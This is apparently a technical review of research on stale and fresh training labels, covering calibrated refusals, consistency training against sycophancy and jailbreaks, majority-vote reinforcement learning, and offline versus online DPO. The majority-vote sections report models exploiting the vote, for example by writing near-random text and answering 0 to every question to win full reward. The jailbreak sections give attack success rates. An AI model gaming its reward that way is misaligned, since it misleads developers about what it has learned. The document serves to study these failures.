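A developer can also wait until training ends and label the finished model's answers. These labels stay current because the model no longer changes. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier on such labels, and its gap was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, not far behind RLCR. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the harm from stale labels, but it does show that one round of labelling can work well if it comes last. The drawback is that the developer has to train and run a second large model.

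Fresh confidence labels don't guarantee good refusals. Gui and colleagues trained models with RLCR and had them refuse whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. Average THS was −23.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and −58.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, both worse than without training. The Llama model wrongly refused about 4% of questions but answered 39% incorrectly, up from 30% before training. Either its confidence was too high on these tasks or the threshold was too low. Gui and colleagues caution that a fixed threshold may not carry over to other tasks.

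## Experiments with self-consistency targets

RLCR needs an answer key to reward accurate confidence. Self-consistency targets do not, because they come from the model's agreement with itself.

### Agreement across prompts

A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong option when the user says they prefer it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train models to answer as if the user had given no opinion. They call the plain question the clean prompt and the version with the opinion the wrapped prompt. They apply the same idea to harmful requests that a model refuses when asked directly but answers when misleading text surrounds them.

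One version of the method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on output tokens and comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The starting model π₀ answers each clean prompt, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give that answer y to the wrapped prompt. The loss is

−log π(y | wrapped prompt), with y drawn from π₀(y | clean prompt)

Irpan and colleagues' own version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal activations instead. Its loss is

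average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped; θ, t, l) − h(clean; θ₀, t, l)‖²

Here h is the vector of activations at token t and layer l, θ is the current weights and θ₀ the starting weights. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training at every position made the model unstable. Before any training, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into a run on the wrapped prompt to check that matching activations would help. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

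Both losses take their targets from the starting weights. Irpan and colleagues call this data "fresh", but it is fresh only at the start of the run. If training changed how the model answers clean prompts, the targets would go out of date like any other label from a snapshot. However, fixing the targets prevents the model from bringing the ACT loss to zero by producing the same activations for every prompt, which it could do if the clean activations could move too.

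#### Old answers from other models

Irpan and colleagues compare BCT with fine-tuning on older answers, which they expect to cause two problems. Specification staleness occurs when the developer has changed the guidelines for the model's responses, so training on the stored answers teaches the model the old ones. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the answers, so copying them makes the new model worse. BCT avoids specification staleness because its targets reflect the guidelines the model has already learned. It can't correct a model that behaves badly on clean prompts, and would only make the bad behaviour more consistent.

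For the sycophancy test, the old answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Irpan and colleagues trained five models and measured how often each avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered plain MMLU questions. Training on the old answers did worse than BCT in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. On Gemma 2 27B, it had no effect on sycophancy, while BCT raised the avoidance rate from 70% to 80%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on the old answers lowered the avoidance rate from 86% to 81% and MMLU accuracy from 90% to 66%. BCT raised the avoidance rate to 89%, and accuracy was 89%.

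In the refusal test, the old answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the results were mixed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on one set of harmful requests and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, old answers | Attacks that succeeded, BCT | Harmless requests answered, old answers | Harmless requests answered, BCT |
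|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.1% | 11.0% | 69.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 2.9% | 87.5% | 73.1% |

Compared with BCT, training on the old answers made both Gemma models refuse more harmful and harmless requests, and made Gemini refuse fewer of both. The source of the answers seems to have changed how readily the models refused more than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. Irpan and colleagues count the 87.5% for Gemini as a significant advantage for the old data, but the test had only 105 prompts and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. MMLU accuracy was lower with the old answers on all three models, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

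Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous generation may not have been outdated enough to do harm. A new model as weak as GPT-3.5 might have done as much damage, so the age of the data may not matter in itself. The old answers also never described the model in training, even at the start, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a model drifts away from its own earlier answers.

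The scores give some hints about such drift. After BCT for sycophancy, accuracy on plain MMLU questions had changed by less than two points on every model, so most of the targets probably still matched the model's behaviour. BCT for refusals changed Gemini's behaviour on ordinary prompts a lot, cutting the share of harmless requests it answered from 98% to 73%. But every target in that dataset was a refusal, and a model that refuses more readily presumably still refuses the clean versions of harmful requests. A run that made the model more compliant would be a harder test of whether the targets stay up to date.

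### Agreement across samples

Majority voting lets a developer train a model on questions without known answers. Suppose the model answers a mathematics question ten times. Six of its answers are 12, which is wrong, and four are 15, which is right. The vote makes 12 the label, so each 12 earns a reward of 1 and each 15 earns 0, the reverse of the correct rewards. The average reward is 0.6, which gives the wrong answers an advantage of 0.4 and the right ones −0.6.

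He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. If the majority answer has probability p, and the developer trains until the model is optimal for that vote under a KL penalty of weight β, the new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the wrong answer rises from 60% to 80% after one round of voting and training, 92% after two and 97% after three, while the right answer falls from 40% to 3%. Real updates make only part of this change each time, but He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability still tends to 100% if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proof.

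The developer can keep the label up to date with the model's most common answer by holding a new vote at every step. But the developer is using the label as a substitute for the correct answer, and if the model's most common answer is wrong, the new label will be wrong too.

#### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Majority-vote training often works well at first. In *TTRL*, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. In another experiment, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its majority vote before training, so the training did more than make the model give its original majority answers more often.

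*TTRL* gives one explanation, the "lucky hit". At the start of the AIME run, the vote was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. If every answer to a question is wrong, the roughly 83% that differ from the most common one still correctly receive a reward of 0. In the example with 12 and 15, however, the answers are concentrated on two values and no reward is correct.

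This explanation is incomplete, because the update on such a question still favours a wrong answer. With an average reward of 0.166, the majority answer has an advantage of 0.834 and every other answer has an advantage of −0.166. Training can therefore push the model toward the wrong answer even when a high share of the rewards are correct.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. The model's weights are shared across questions, so each update combines the effects of every question in the batch. Wilson, Huang and Huang estimate that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. The updates from wrong labels pointed in different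 directions and mostly cancelled, while those from correct labels reinforced each other.

The errors cancel only if they have nothing in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of correct rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the rule reversed 31%, the cosine was slightly negative, so the update pointed away from the correct one. This fits the pattern for stale labels, where errors concentrated on one kind of question do more damage than scattered ones.

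Wilson and colleagues' training runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single Qwen model. They note that Qwen models also improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gains from voting may not come from the votes. At step 20, voting had raised the accuracy of single answers on a mathematics benchmark by 24 points, compared with 26 for true labels. But it had raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer over 64 attempts by only 3 points, compared with 10 for true labels.

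#### Collapse onto a single answer

Performance often falls in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes from three sets of mathematics problems. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on true answers. On the hardest set, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. As it fell, the reward for agreement and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

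*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions. Qwen2.5-3B was asked how to prepare a sucrose solution. It correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for an unrelated question about a wheel, but again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's attempts agreed.

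A model that answers 0 to every question is stable in the sense used for repeated retraining, because a new vote would give the same labels. However, He and colleagues' proof does not describe this outcome. It assumes that each question's majority answer never changes, so training would leave different answers to different questions. A model can only reach 0 everywhere if its original majority answers change. The proof explains how a wrong answer becomes dominant on one question, but not how the same answer spreads to the whole dataset.

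He et al. studied this broader collapse by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with different temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of answers per question. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on datasets of 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the vote. They suggest that a small dataset lets the model memorise separate answers, whereas a large one pushes it toward a general shortcut. They also trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. It settled on the wrong answers but still improved on other benchmarks.

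Collapse can also begin on individual questions while average accuracy is still rising. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each question separately across three models. Accuracy got worse on 21.6% of questions, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the declines were in weaker models. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of questions, although its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of questions.

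Votes can also become less accurate because the questions get harder. In *R-Zero* (2025), one model writes problems and another learns to solve them, using majority votes as labels. The problem-writer's reward is highest when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer, which is when votes are least reliable. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of R-Zero's vote labels fell from 79% to 63% during training. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. More frequent voting wouldn't have prevented this, because the votes already came from the latest solver.

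#### Remedies that keep the vote current

A majority vote can be wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because too few samples were drawn to show which answer is most common. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over 9 samples picks the wrong one about 27% of the time. With 65 samples, this falls to about 5%. More samples don't help if the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the most common answer is wrong, this generally can't be detected without outside information. Their method therefore deals only with sampling error, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings.

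Lin and colleagues look for warning signs in the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer differs from the previous step. It rises early in training, while votes are split among several answers, and then falls before accuracy does. A low flip rate would mean that a stored hint label remains true, but here it can mean that the vote has settled on a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues give less weight to questions whose vote keeps changing, and give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. They also skip some updates on questions where one answer has come to dominate after a split vote. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with ordinary voting to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

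Another remedy, from *Co-rewarding* (2025), combines the two kinds of consistency by taking votes on both the original question and a rephrased version. In its experiments, the accuracy of ordinary votes eventually fell sharply, while the accuracy of votes that used both versions stayed stable. A model that answers 0 to everything would still give matching answers to both versions, so this makes the shortcut harder to find but doesn't remove it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by checking answers with an outside tool before the vote.

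#### Frozen votes

Shafayat and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy: they took all the votes from the starting model and trained on those stored labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as it did with new votes at every step.

Freezing the votes doesn't help in the example with 12 and 15, because the starting model's vote is already wrong, but it does remove the reward for collapse. If the votes are retaken during training, a model that answers 0 to every question earns full marks because all its attempts agree. With stored votes, 0 earns a reward only on questions where it was the original majority answer. The stored labels are useful because the model can't change them by changing its answers, which is also why they no longer describe the current model accurately. A frozen teacher protects self-distillation in much the same way.

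Lin and colleagues looked at the MATH-500 questions that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing worse on. The correct answer won about 58% of votes on these questions early in training and almost none by the final third. Storing the vote at the start and using it throughout training would have kept many of these labels correct. But these questions overstate the benefit, because Lin and colleagues selected them by their bad outcome. A stored vote would also have kept wrong labels on any questions where the vote later improved.

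*TTRL* argues for new votes on the grounds that a better model produces better labels. Wilson and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. At step 20 of their run, they relabelled the current model's answers with votes from the starting model. The old votes were right on 33% of questions and the new ones on 35%, but the old votes delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for the new ones. Their figures imply that the update based on old votes pointed about 25 degrees away from the correct direction, and the update based on new votes about 14 degrees.

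These results are compatible with Shafayat and colleagues' finding. Wilson and colleagues measured a single update early in training, before any collapse, and found that the old votes mostly made the step smaller. Shafayat and colleagues compared whole runs, where slower progress can be worthwhile if it prevents a later collapse. Frozen votes seem to slow the model's progress somewhat while it is improving, and to protect it once agreement among its answers no longer correlates with correctness.

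In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) keep the votes fixed within each training round and take new ones between rounds. For each question, the model samples eight answers and is trained to prefer an answer with the most votes to one with the fewest. Pairs with a larger gap in votes get more weight. In the first round, they kept only questions where at least half the votes went to the same answer. They raised this threshold to 70% for the second round on GSM8K because the trained model's answers agreed more often, which made a given level of agreement weaker evidence of correctness.

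Llama-3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.2% to 61.0% in the first round and to 63.9% in the second, close to the 64.3% reached with true answers. The second round added only 2.9 points, although it had much better votes to learn from. On test questions, the majority answer was right 51.8% of the time before the first round, 71.5% after it, and 71.1% after the second. Prasad and colleagues didn't run a second round on the old votes, so it isn't clear that the new ones caused even the 2.9-point gain.

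The choice between old and new votes therefore depends on whether the model's majority answers are becoming more or less accurate, which can't be judged from agreement alone. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement rose much faster under voting than under true labels, with no matching gain in accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used them to stop training close to peak performance on every other test. A developer could use a similar set to decide when to replace frozen votes, accepting new ones only if they are more accurate.

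## Comparisons of offline, iterated and online preference training

In preference training, a separate judge usually decides which of two answers is better. Unlike a majority vote among the model's own answers, the judge's verdict doesn't change with the model, but the pairs still go out of date once the model stops writing answers like them. Developers can train on one stored set of pairs (offline), collect new pairs between rounds (iterated) or collect them at every step (online). Training on new pairs gives better results in most published comparisons, but those runs often also use more judgements or a better judge.

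### The DPO loss and a single update

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and

m = β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)]

π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was at the start. The margin m measures how far the model has shifted toward the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one, since the reference. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. A gradient step of size η changes the weights by

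ηβ σ(−m) [∇ log π(y₊ | x) − ∇ log π(y₋ | x)]

This makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and σ(−m) scales the size of the update. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the scaling factor is 0.5. Suppose each answer has 1,000 tokens, and training makes each token of the preferred answer 1% more probable and each token of the rejected answer 1% less probable. The two log-ratios are then about 10 and −10. With β = 0.1, m is 2 and the scaling factor falls to 0.12, so further training on this pair changes the model little.

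The strength of a DPO update depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers have changed from the reference model, not on how likely the model is to write either answer now. DPO has no equivalent of the importance weights used in RL, so a pair of answers that the model would never write can still produce a full-strength update.

### What ages besides the pairs

The reference model also goes out of date as the trained model moves away from it. DPO has the same optimum as RL with a KL penalty, where an answer with reward r has a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) e^(r/β). Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by β. Training to the optimum gives the better answer a probability of 73%, and further rounds with the same reference leave it there. If the developer resets the reference to the latest model before each round, the probability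 rises to 88% after two rounds and 95% after three.

Resetting the reference for R rounds therefore has the same effect at the optimum as dividing β by R. An iterated run that resets it can drift further than an offline run with the same β, which could explain part of its advantage. Resetting also returns every margin to zero, so pairs the model had already learned produce full-strength updates again. TR-DPO, a 2024 variant, updates the reference during the run rather than between rounds.

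The model that scores the answers can also go out of date, as the frozen reward model did in the PRIME experiments. Online training doesn't remove this problem. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, point out that even methods that sample new answers at every step usually score them with a reward model learned from old preference data.

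### The three procedures and what they cost

Suppose a developer has N prompts. Offline DPO works as follows:

1. Collect two answers to each prompt, from the starting model or from other models.
2. Ask the judge which answer in each pair is better.
3. Train on the stored pairs, usually with the starting model as the reference.

This takes N judgements, which the developer can use again for later models.

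Iterated DPO adds a preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe this version:

1. Fit a preference model to the stored pairs.
2. Take a new share of the prompts and have the current model write K answers to each.
3. Use the preference model to choose the best and worst answer to each prompt.
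4. Run DPO on these pairs, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

The main experiment used about 4,700 prompts (N), split equally across three rounds, with 8 new answers per prompt (K). The preference model therefore had to score about 37,600 answers. This required no human labels beyond the original 4,700, but generating and scoring the answers took compute.

Online DPO repeats a shorter cycle at every step:

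1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt in the batch.
2. The judge picks the better one.
3. The model takes one DPO step on these pairs, and the developer discards them.

One pass through the prompts takes N judgements, the same number as offline DPO. But each judgement has to arrive before the next update, and the developer can't reuse the pairs as fresh data later. Human judges are too expensive for this, so a language model usually judges instead. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early version called online AI feedback (OAIF), in which a language model compares two new answers at each iteration.

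An AI judge can also score each answer instead of choosing between two. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that AI scores agreed with human judgements more consistently than AI choices did, and their score-based method outperformed OAIF. Both methods used fresh answers, so this is a comparison of label types, not of fresh and old labels.

### Delayed samples and reused samples

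A sample may be out of date because it was drawn several updates before its first use or because the model has already trained on it several times. Tajwar and colleagues separated these two causes in 2024, mostly with small models and artificial tasks. In their first set of experiments, they used every sample once and took each gradient step on 64 samples, but they drew the samples in batches of 64 to 256. In a batch of 256, the last 64 samples are three updates old when the model trains on them.

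Even this short delay slowed learning when the model had to change a lot. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and PPO learned more slowly with larger batches. In another, the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote often, and the delay made no significant difference. Delay also lowered the reward of two other algorithms when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, a more realistic task.

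In the second set of experiments, the model took several gradient steps on the same samples. PPO did about as well with eight uses of each sample as with one. A method that trains on the best of several answers improved when it used each sample twice, but too much reuse made it worse. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's off-policy correction, which stops samples from contributing to the updates once the current model has moved too far from the one that produced them. Without the correction, training on old samples keeps moving the model back toward its earlier behaviour.

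This explains why PPO tolerated reuse better than the simpler method, but not why delay hurt PPO, which used the same correction in those runs. The experiments therefore don't give a general limit on how old a sample can be.

Tajwar and colleagues also tried DPO with new answers from the current model, ranked by a learned reward model. In the length tasks where the model had to change a lot, this method learned much faster than offline DPO and reached a better result. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also found a clear advantage for online methods, and concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data alone could explain it. Later studies suggest that whether online training does better depends on the model, and that part of the advantage comes from the judge.

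### Fresh pairs help some models and not others

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one of the better-controlled comparisons in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*. They trained each model for two rounds, using either stored or fresh pairs of answers in each round. The stored answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many language models. The model being trained generated the fresh answers at the start of the round. Both sets of pairs used the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled the fresh pairs and relabelled the stored ones so that both sets followed the same preferences.

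The table gives each model's win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 prompts. A GPT-4 model makes the comparisons, and the win rates are adjusted for its bias toward longer answers.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
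| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 gained more from fresh pairs in every comparison. Zephyr did best with stored pairs followed by fresh ones, and did worse after two fresh rounds than after one stored round. Phi-2 did slightly better with stored pairs, though its scores differ so little that some of the differences may be noise. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B also did better with stored pairs than with fresh ones whenever the two were compared from the same checkpoint.

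Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, a weak model rarely writes good answers, so it needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, the model can write good answers and benefits more from choosing among them. The results fit this account, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through preference training before the experiment, while Zephyr and Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning.

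A developer can test which stage a model is in before collecting a full set of fresh pairs. Sun and colleagues take 2,000 prompts, have the judge compare the model's answers with the stored ones, and use fresh pairs if the model's answers win more than half the comparisons. The starting Llama-3 model won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. (The printed formula gives the share won by the stored answers, which contradicts both the algorithm and the paper's interpretation of the scores.) The test takes about 3.2% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. Its prediction was wrong in one of the nine cases in the table. After a round of training on fresh pairs, Zephyr's answers won 58% of comparisons, but stored pairs still helped it more.

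#### Separating freshness from quality

Llama-3's large gain may not be due to freshness alone, because its own answers were also better than the stored ones. Sun and colleagues checked this by training Zephyr on a third set of pairs, which contained good answers written by Llama-3 rather than by Zephyr itself.

After a first round of training on stored pairs, Zephyr gained 3.0 points from a second round on stored pairs, 8.6 from one on Llama-3's pairs and 12.5 from one on its own fresh pairs. Llama-3's pairs therefore gave more than half of the advantage of fresh pairs over stored ones, without any sampling from Zephyr. The remaining 4 points are better evidence that freshness helps, but they disappear without the correction for length, when Llama-3's pairs scored 37.0% and Zephyr's own scored 36.9%. The run with two stored rounds also seems to have used the same pairs twice, so repetition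 may explain some of its disadvantage.

The pairs in these experiments were fresh only at the start of each round. Each round used about 61,000 pairs, with 128 in each update, so the model took roughly 480 steps per round. Most of the pairs were therefore very old by the standard of the 2024 experiments on delay, but training on them still raised Llama-3's win rate by about 10 points in each round. Sampling between rounds can evidently work well, even though the pairs are less fresh than in online training.

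### How much of the advantage comes from the judge

Zhang and colleagues began by asking why iterated DPO does better than offline DPO when both learn from the same original labels. The iterated run's new labels come from a preference model trained on the original ones, so they add no new information about what people prefer.

One experiment compared offline and iterated DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger Mistral model, treated as the source of true preferences, labelled the original pairs and scored the final results. Iterated DPO won an average of 72.7% of comparisons against two sets of reference answers, while offline DPO won 63.3%. Each run trained on one pair per prompt, but in the iterated run each pair could be selected from eight new answers.

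This is partly because the separate preference model learned the preferences more accurately than the DPO model. DPO stores preferences in the probabilities of whole answers, which involves far more adjustable quantities than a single score for each answer. When the researchers flipped labels at random, the DPO model could memorise the false labels but the preference model could not. The preference model may therefore correct some labelling errors when it judges new answers.

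Zhang and colleagues then brought this benefit to offline training. Their method, DP3O, fits the same kind of preference model, but uses it to estimate the probability that the preferred answer in each stored pair is the better one. The DPO model trains on a mixture of these probabilities and the original labels, and never on new answers of its own.

DP3O won 68.0% of comparisons, which closes about half the gap between offline and iterated DPO. It scored 4.7 points below iterated DPO in this experiment, although the abstract calls the results "comparable". Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterated DPO. Old pairs with better labels therefore gave about half the improvement that had seemed to come from new answers. The rest may come from freshness, the choice among eight answers, or both.

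### The case for good old pairs

The best argument for keeping old pairs is that the quality of the preferred answer often matters more than its age. Pan, Cai and colleagues (*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, with five answers to each prompt ranked by a reward model. When they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the preferred answer, the AlpacaEval win rate rose steadily from 25.8% with low-quality preferred answers to 36.5% with the best ones. When they kept the best answer as the preferred one and varied the rejected answer, it stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

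They also tested whether it helps to refresh only the rejected answers. The preferred answers stayed fixed, while the current model wrote a new rejected answer each time. A short calculation shows why this adds little. Averaged over the model's own answers, the gradient of the log-probability is zero:

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

When β is small, σ(−m) stays close to 0.5 for every pair, so the updates that lower the probability of the rejected answers nearly cancel. The remaining update is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference. The experimental results were consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% and supervised fine-tuning reached 35.8%. On a second dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

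The calculation doesn't apply when the current model writes both answers and a judge chooses between them, because the judge's choice makes the preferred and rejected answers differ systematically, so the pushes don't cancel. Fresh sampling helps DPO mainly when it can produce better preferred answers.

A small share of on-policy data may be enough to improve results. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality preferred answers, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With the high-quality answers, accuracy on school mathematics rose by about one point, but the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two.

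#### Research agents and the price of live training

Fresh data costs much more for agents that search the web. In *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learns to answer difficult research questions entirely offline. It first imitates about 33,000 records of successful searches, then trains with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. For comparison, the researchers ran 50 steps of online RL on a similar model. The searches alone cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

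DPO improved the OffSeeker agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. After DPO, OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online RL, on three benchmarks and lost on the other three. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of difficult search questions in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6% and WebExplorer-8B scored 31.8%.

These results show that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but they provide little evidence about the effect of old pairs. The fine-tuned agent wrote the answers in the DPO pairs just before DPO began, so the data was up to date when training started. The competing agents also trained on different questions and different amounts of data.

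Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of their training at zero, which leaves out the live searches needed to collect the data. Their synthesized questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls, so 33,000 records would take roughly 370,000 calls. At their price of $1 per thousand searches, those calls would cost about $370 if each were a single search, not counting the records they discarded. Offline data is still cheaper in the long run because other developers can reuse it.

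The benefit of online RL also varies a lot between agents. In the published scores that Zhou and colleagues collected, it raised the 30-billion-parameter agent WebSailor-v2 from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, while DeepDive-9B fell slightly, from 15.7% to 15.1%. A developer can't infer from OffSeeker's results how much a particular agent would have gained from online RL.

### Which comparisons are fair

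| Comparison | Judge | Prompts | Judgements and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues: immediate or delayed samples | Same | Same | Same number per update |
| Sun and colleagues: stored or fresh pairs | Same | Same | Same number of pairs per round, though the stored pairs seem to repeat in the second |
| Zhang and colleagues: offline or iterated DPO | Same original labels, but the iterated run adds a preference model | Same | One pair per prompt in both, but the iterated run chooses it from eight newly scored answers |
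| Pan and colleagues: fresh rejected answers or fine-tuning | Same ranking of preferred answers | Same | Same preferred answers, with no rejected answers in fine-tuning |
| Zhou and colleagues: OffSeeker or online agents | Different | Different | Different |

The two studies in the first two rows provide the best evidence for fresh pairs. Tajwar and colleagues saw slower learning when they changed only the delay. With the same judge, prompts and number of pairs per round, Llama-3 reached 44.5% after two rounds on fresh pairs and 27.8% after two rounds on stored pairs. Better answers may explain part of that gap, but it is too large to dismiss.

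The same study provides some of the best evidence for using stored pairs, since a first round on them improved Zephyr more than twice as much as a round on fresh pairs. Together with the results on answer quality, this suggests training first on good answers from stronger models, then on fresh pairs once the model's own answers begin to beat them. Zephyr did best with this order. Llama-3 was already past that point and did better with fresh pairs from the start.

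### When an old pair does harm

Most of the old pairs in these studies were only less useful than fresh ones, but old pairs can do harm when an update moves probability toward answers that neither the judge nor the developer wanted. This can't be detected from the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the first example, the preferred answer had become e¹⁰ times more likely and the rejected one e¹⁰ times less likely. If the preferred answer had instead become e¹⁰ times less likely and the rejected one e³⁰ times less likely, the margin would still be 2 and the loss would be the same.

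Tajwar and colleagues found that both the preferred and rejected answers lost probability when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO. The lost probability went to answers outside the dataset, which could be better or worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model and more distinct pairs, the preferred answers became more likely. Both answers can therefore lose probability even when the pairs are fresh, but when a pair is old, the developer can predict less well where that probability will go.

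For example, suppose an old rejected answer contains token C at a position where the current model gives token A a probability of 90%, B 9% and C 1%. A gradient step against C lowers its score and raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their current probabilities. A large step might leave A at 95.6%, B at 4.3% and C at 0.2%. The update has about halved the probability of B, even though the judge compared two old answers and never considered A or B. If A is a bad habit that the model picked up during training, training on the old pair has strengthened it.

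This example treats the token in isolation, and the model may now rarely reach that point in an answer. The update can still affect its current answers, because the same weights determine both the token's probability and those answers. Tajwar and colleagues prove a related result for complete answers, showing that probability taken from rejected answers goes disproportionately to the answers the model was already most likely to give.

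Old rejected answers also push the model away from the snapshot that wrote them. The pushes against rejected answers cancel on average when they come from the current model, but not when they come from the snapshot π₀. If all pairs have about equal strength, the average push then follows

−Σ π₀(y | x) ∇ log πₜ(y | x) = ∇ KL(π₀ ‖ πₜ)

Lowering the probability of these answers therefore increases the drift from the snapshot, whether or not the answers were bad. This effect is zero at first and grows as the model moves away from the snapshot. If the preferred answers also came from the snapshot, raising their probability offsets much of the effect. If a person or another model wrote them, the effect remains, although the factor σ(−m) weakens it once the model has learned the pairs.

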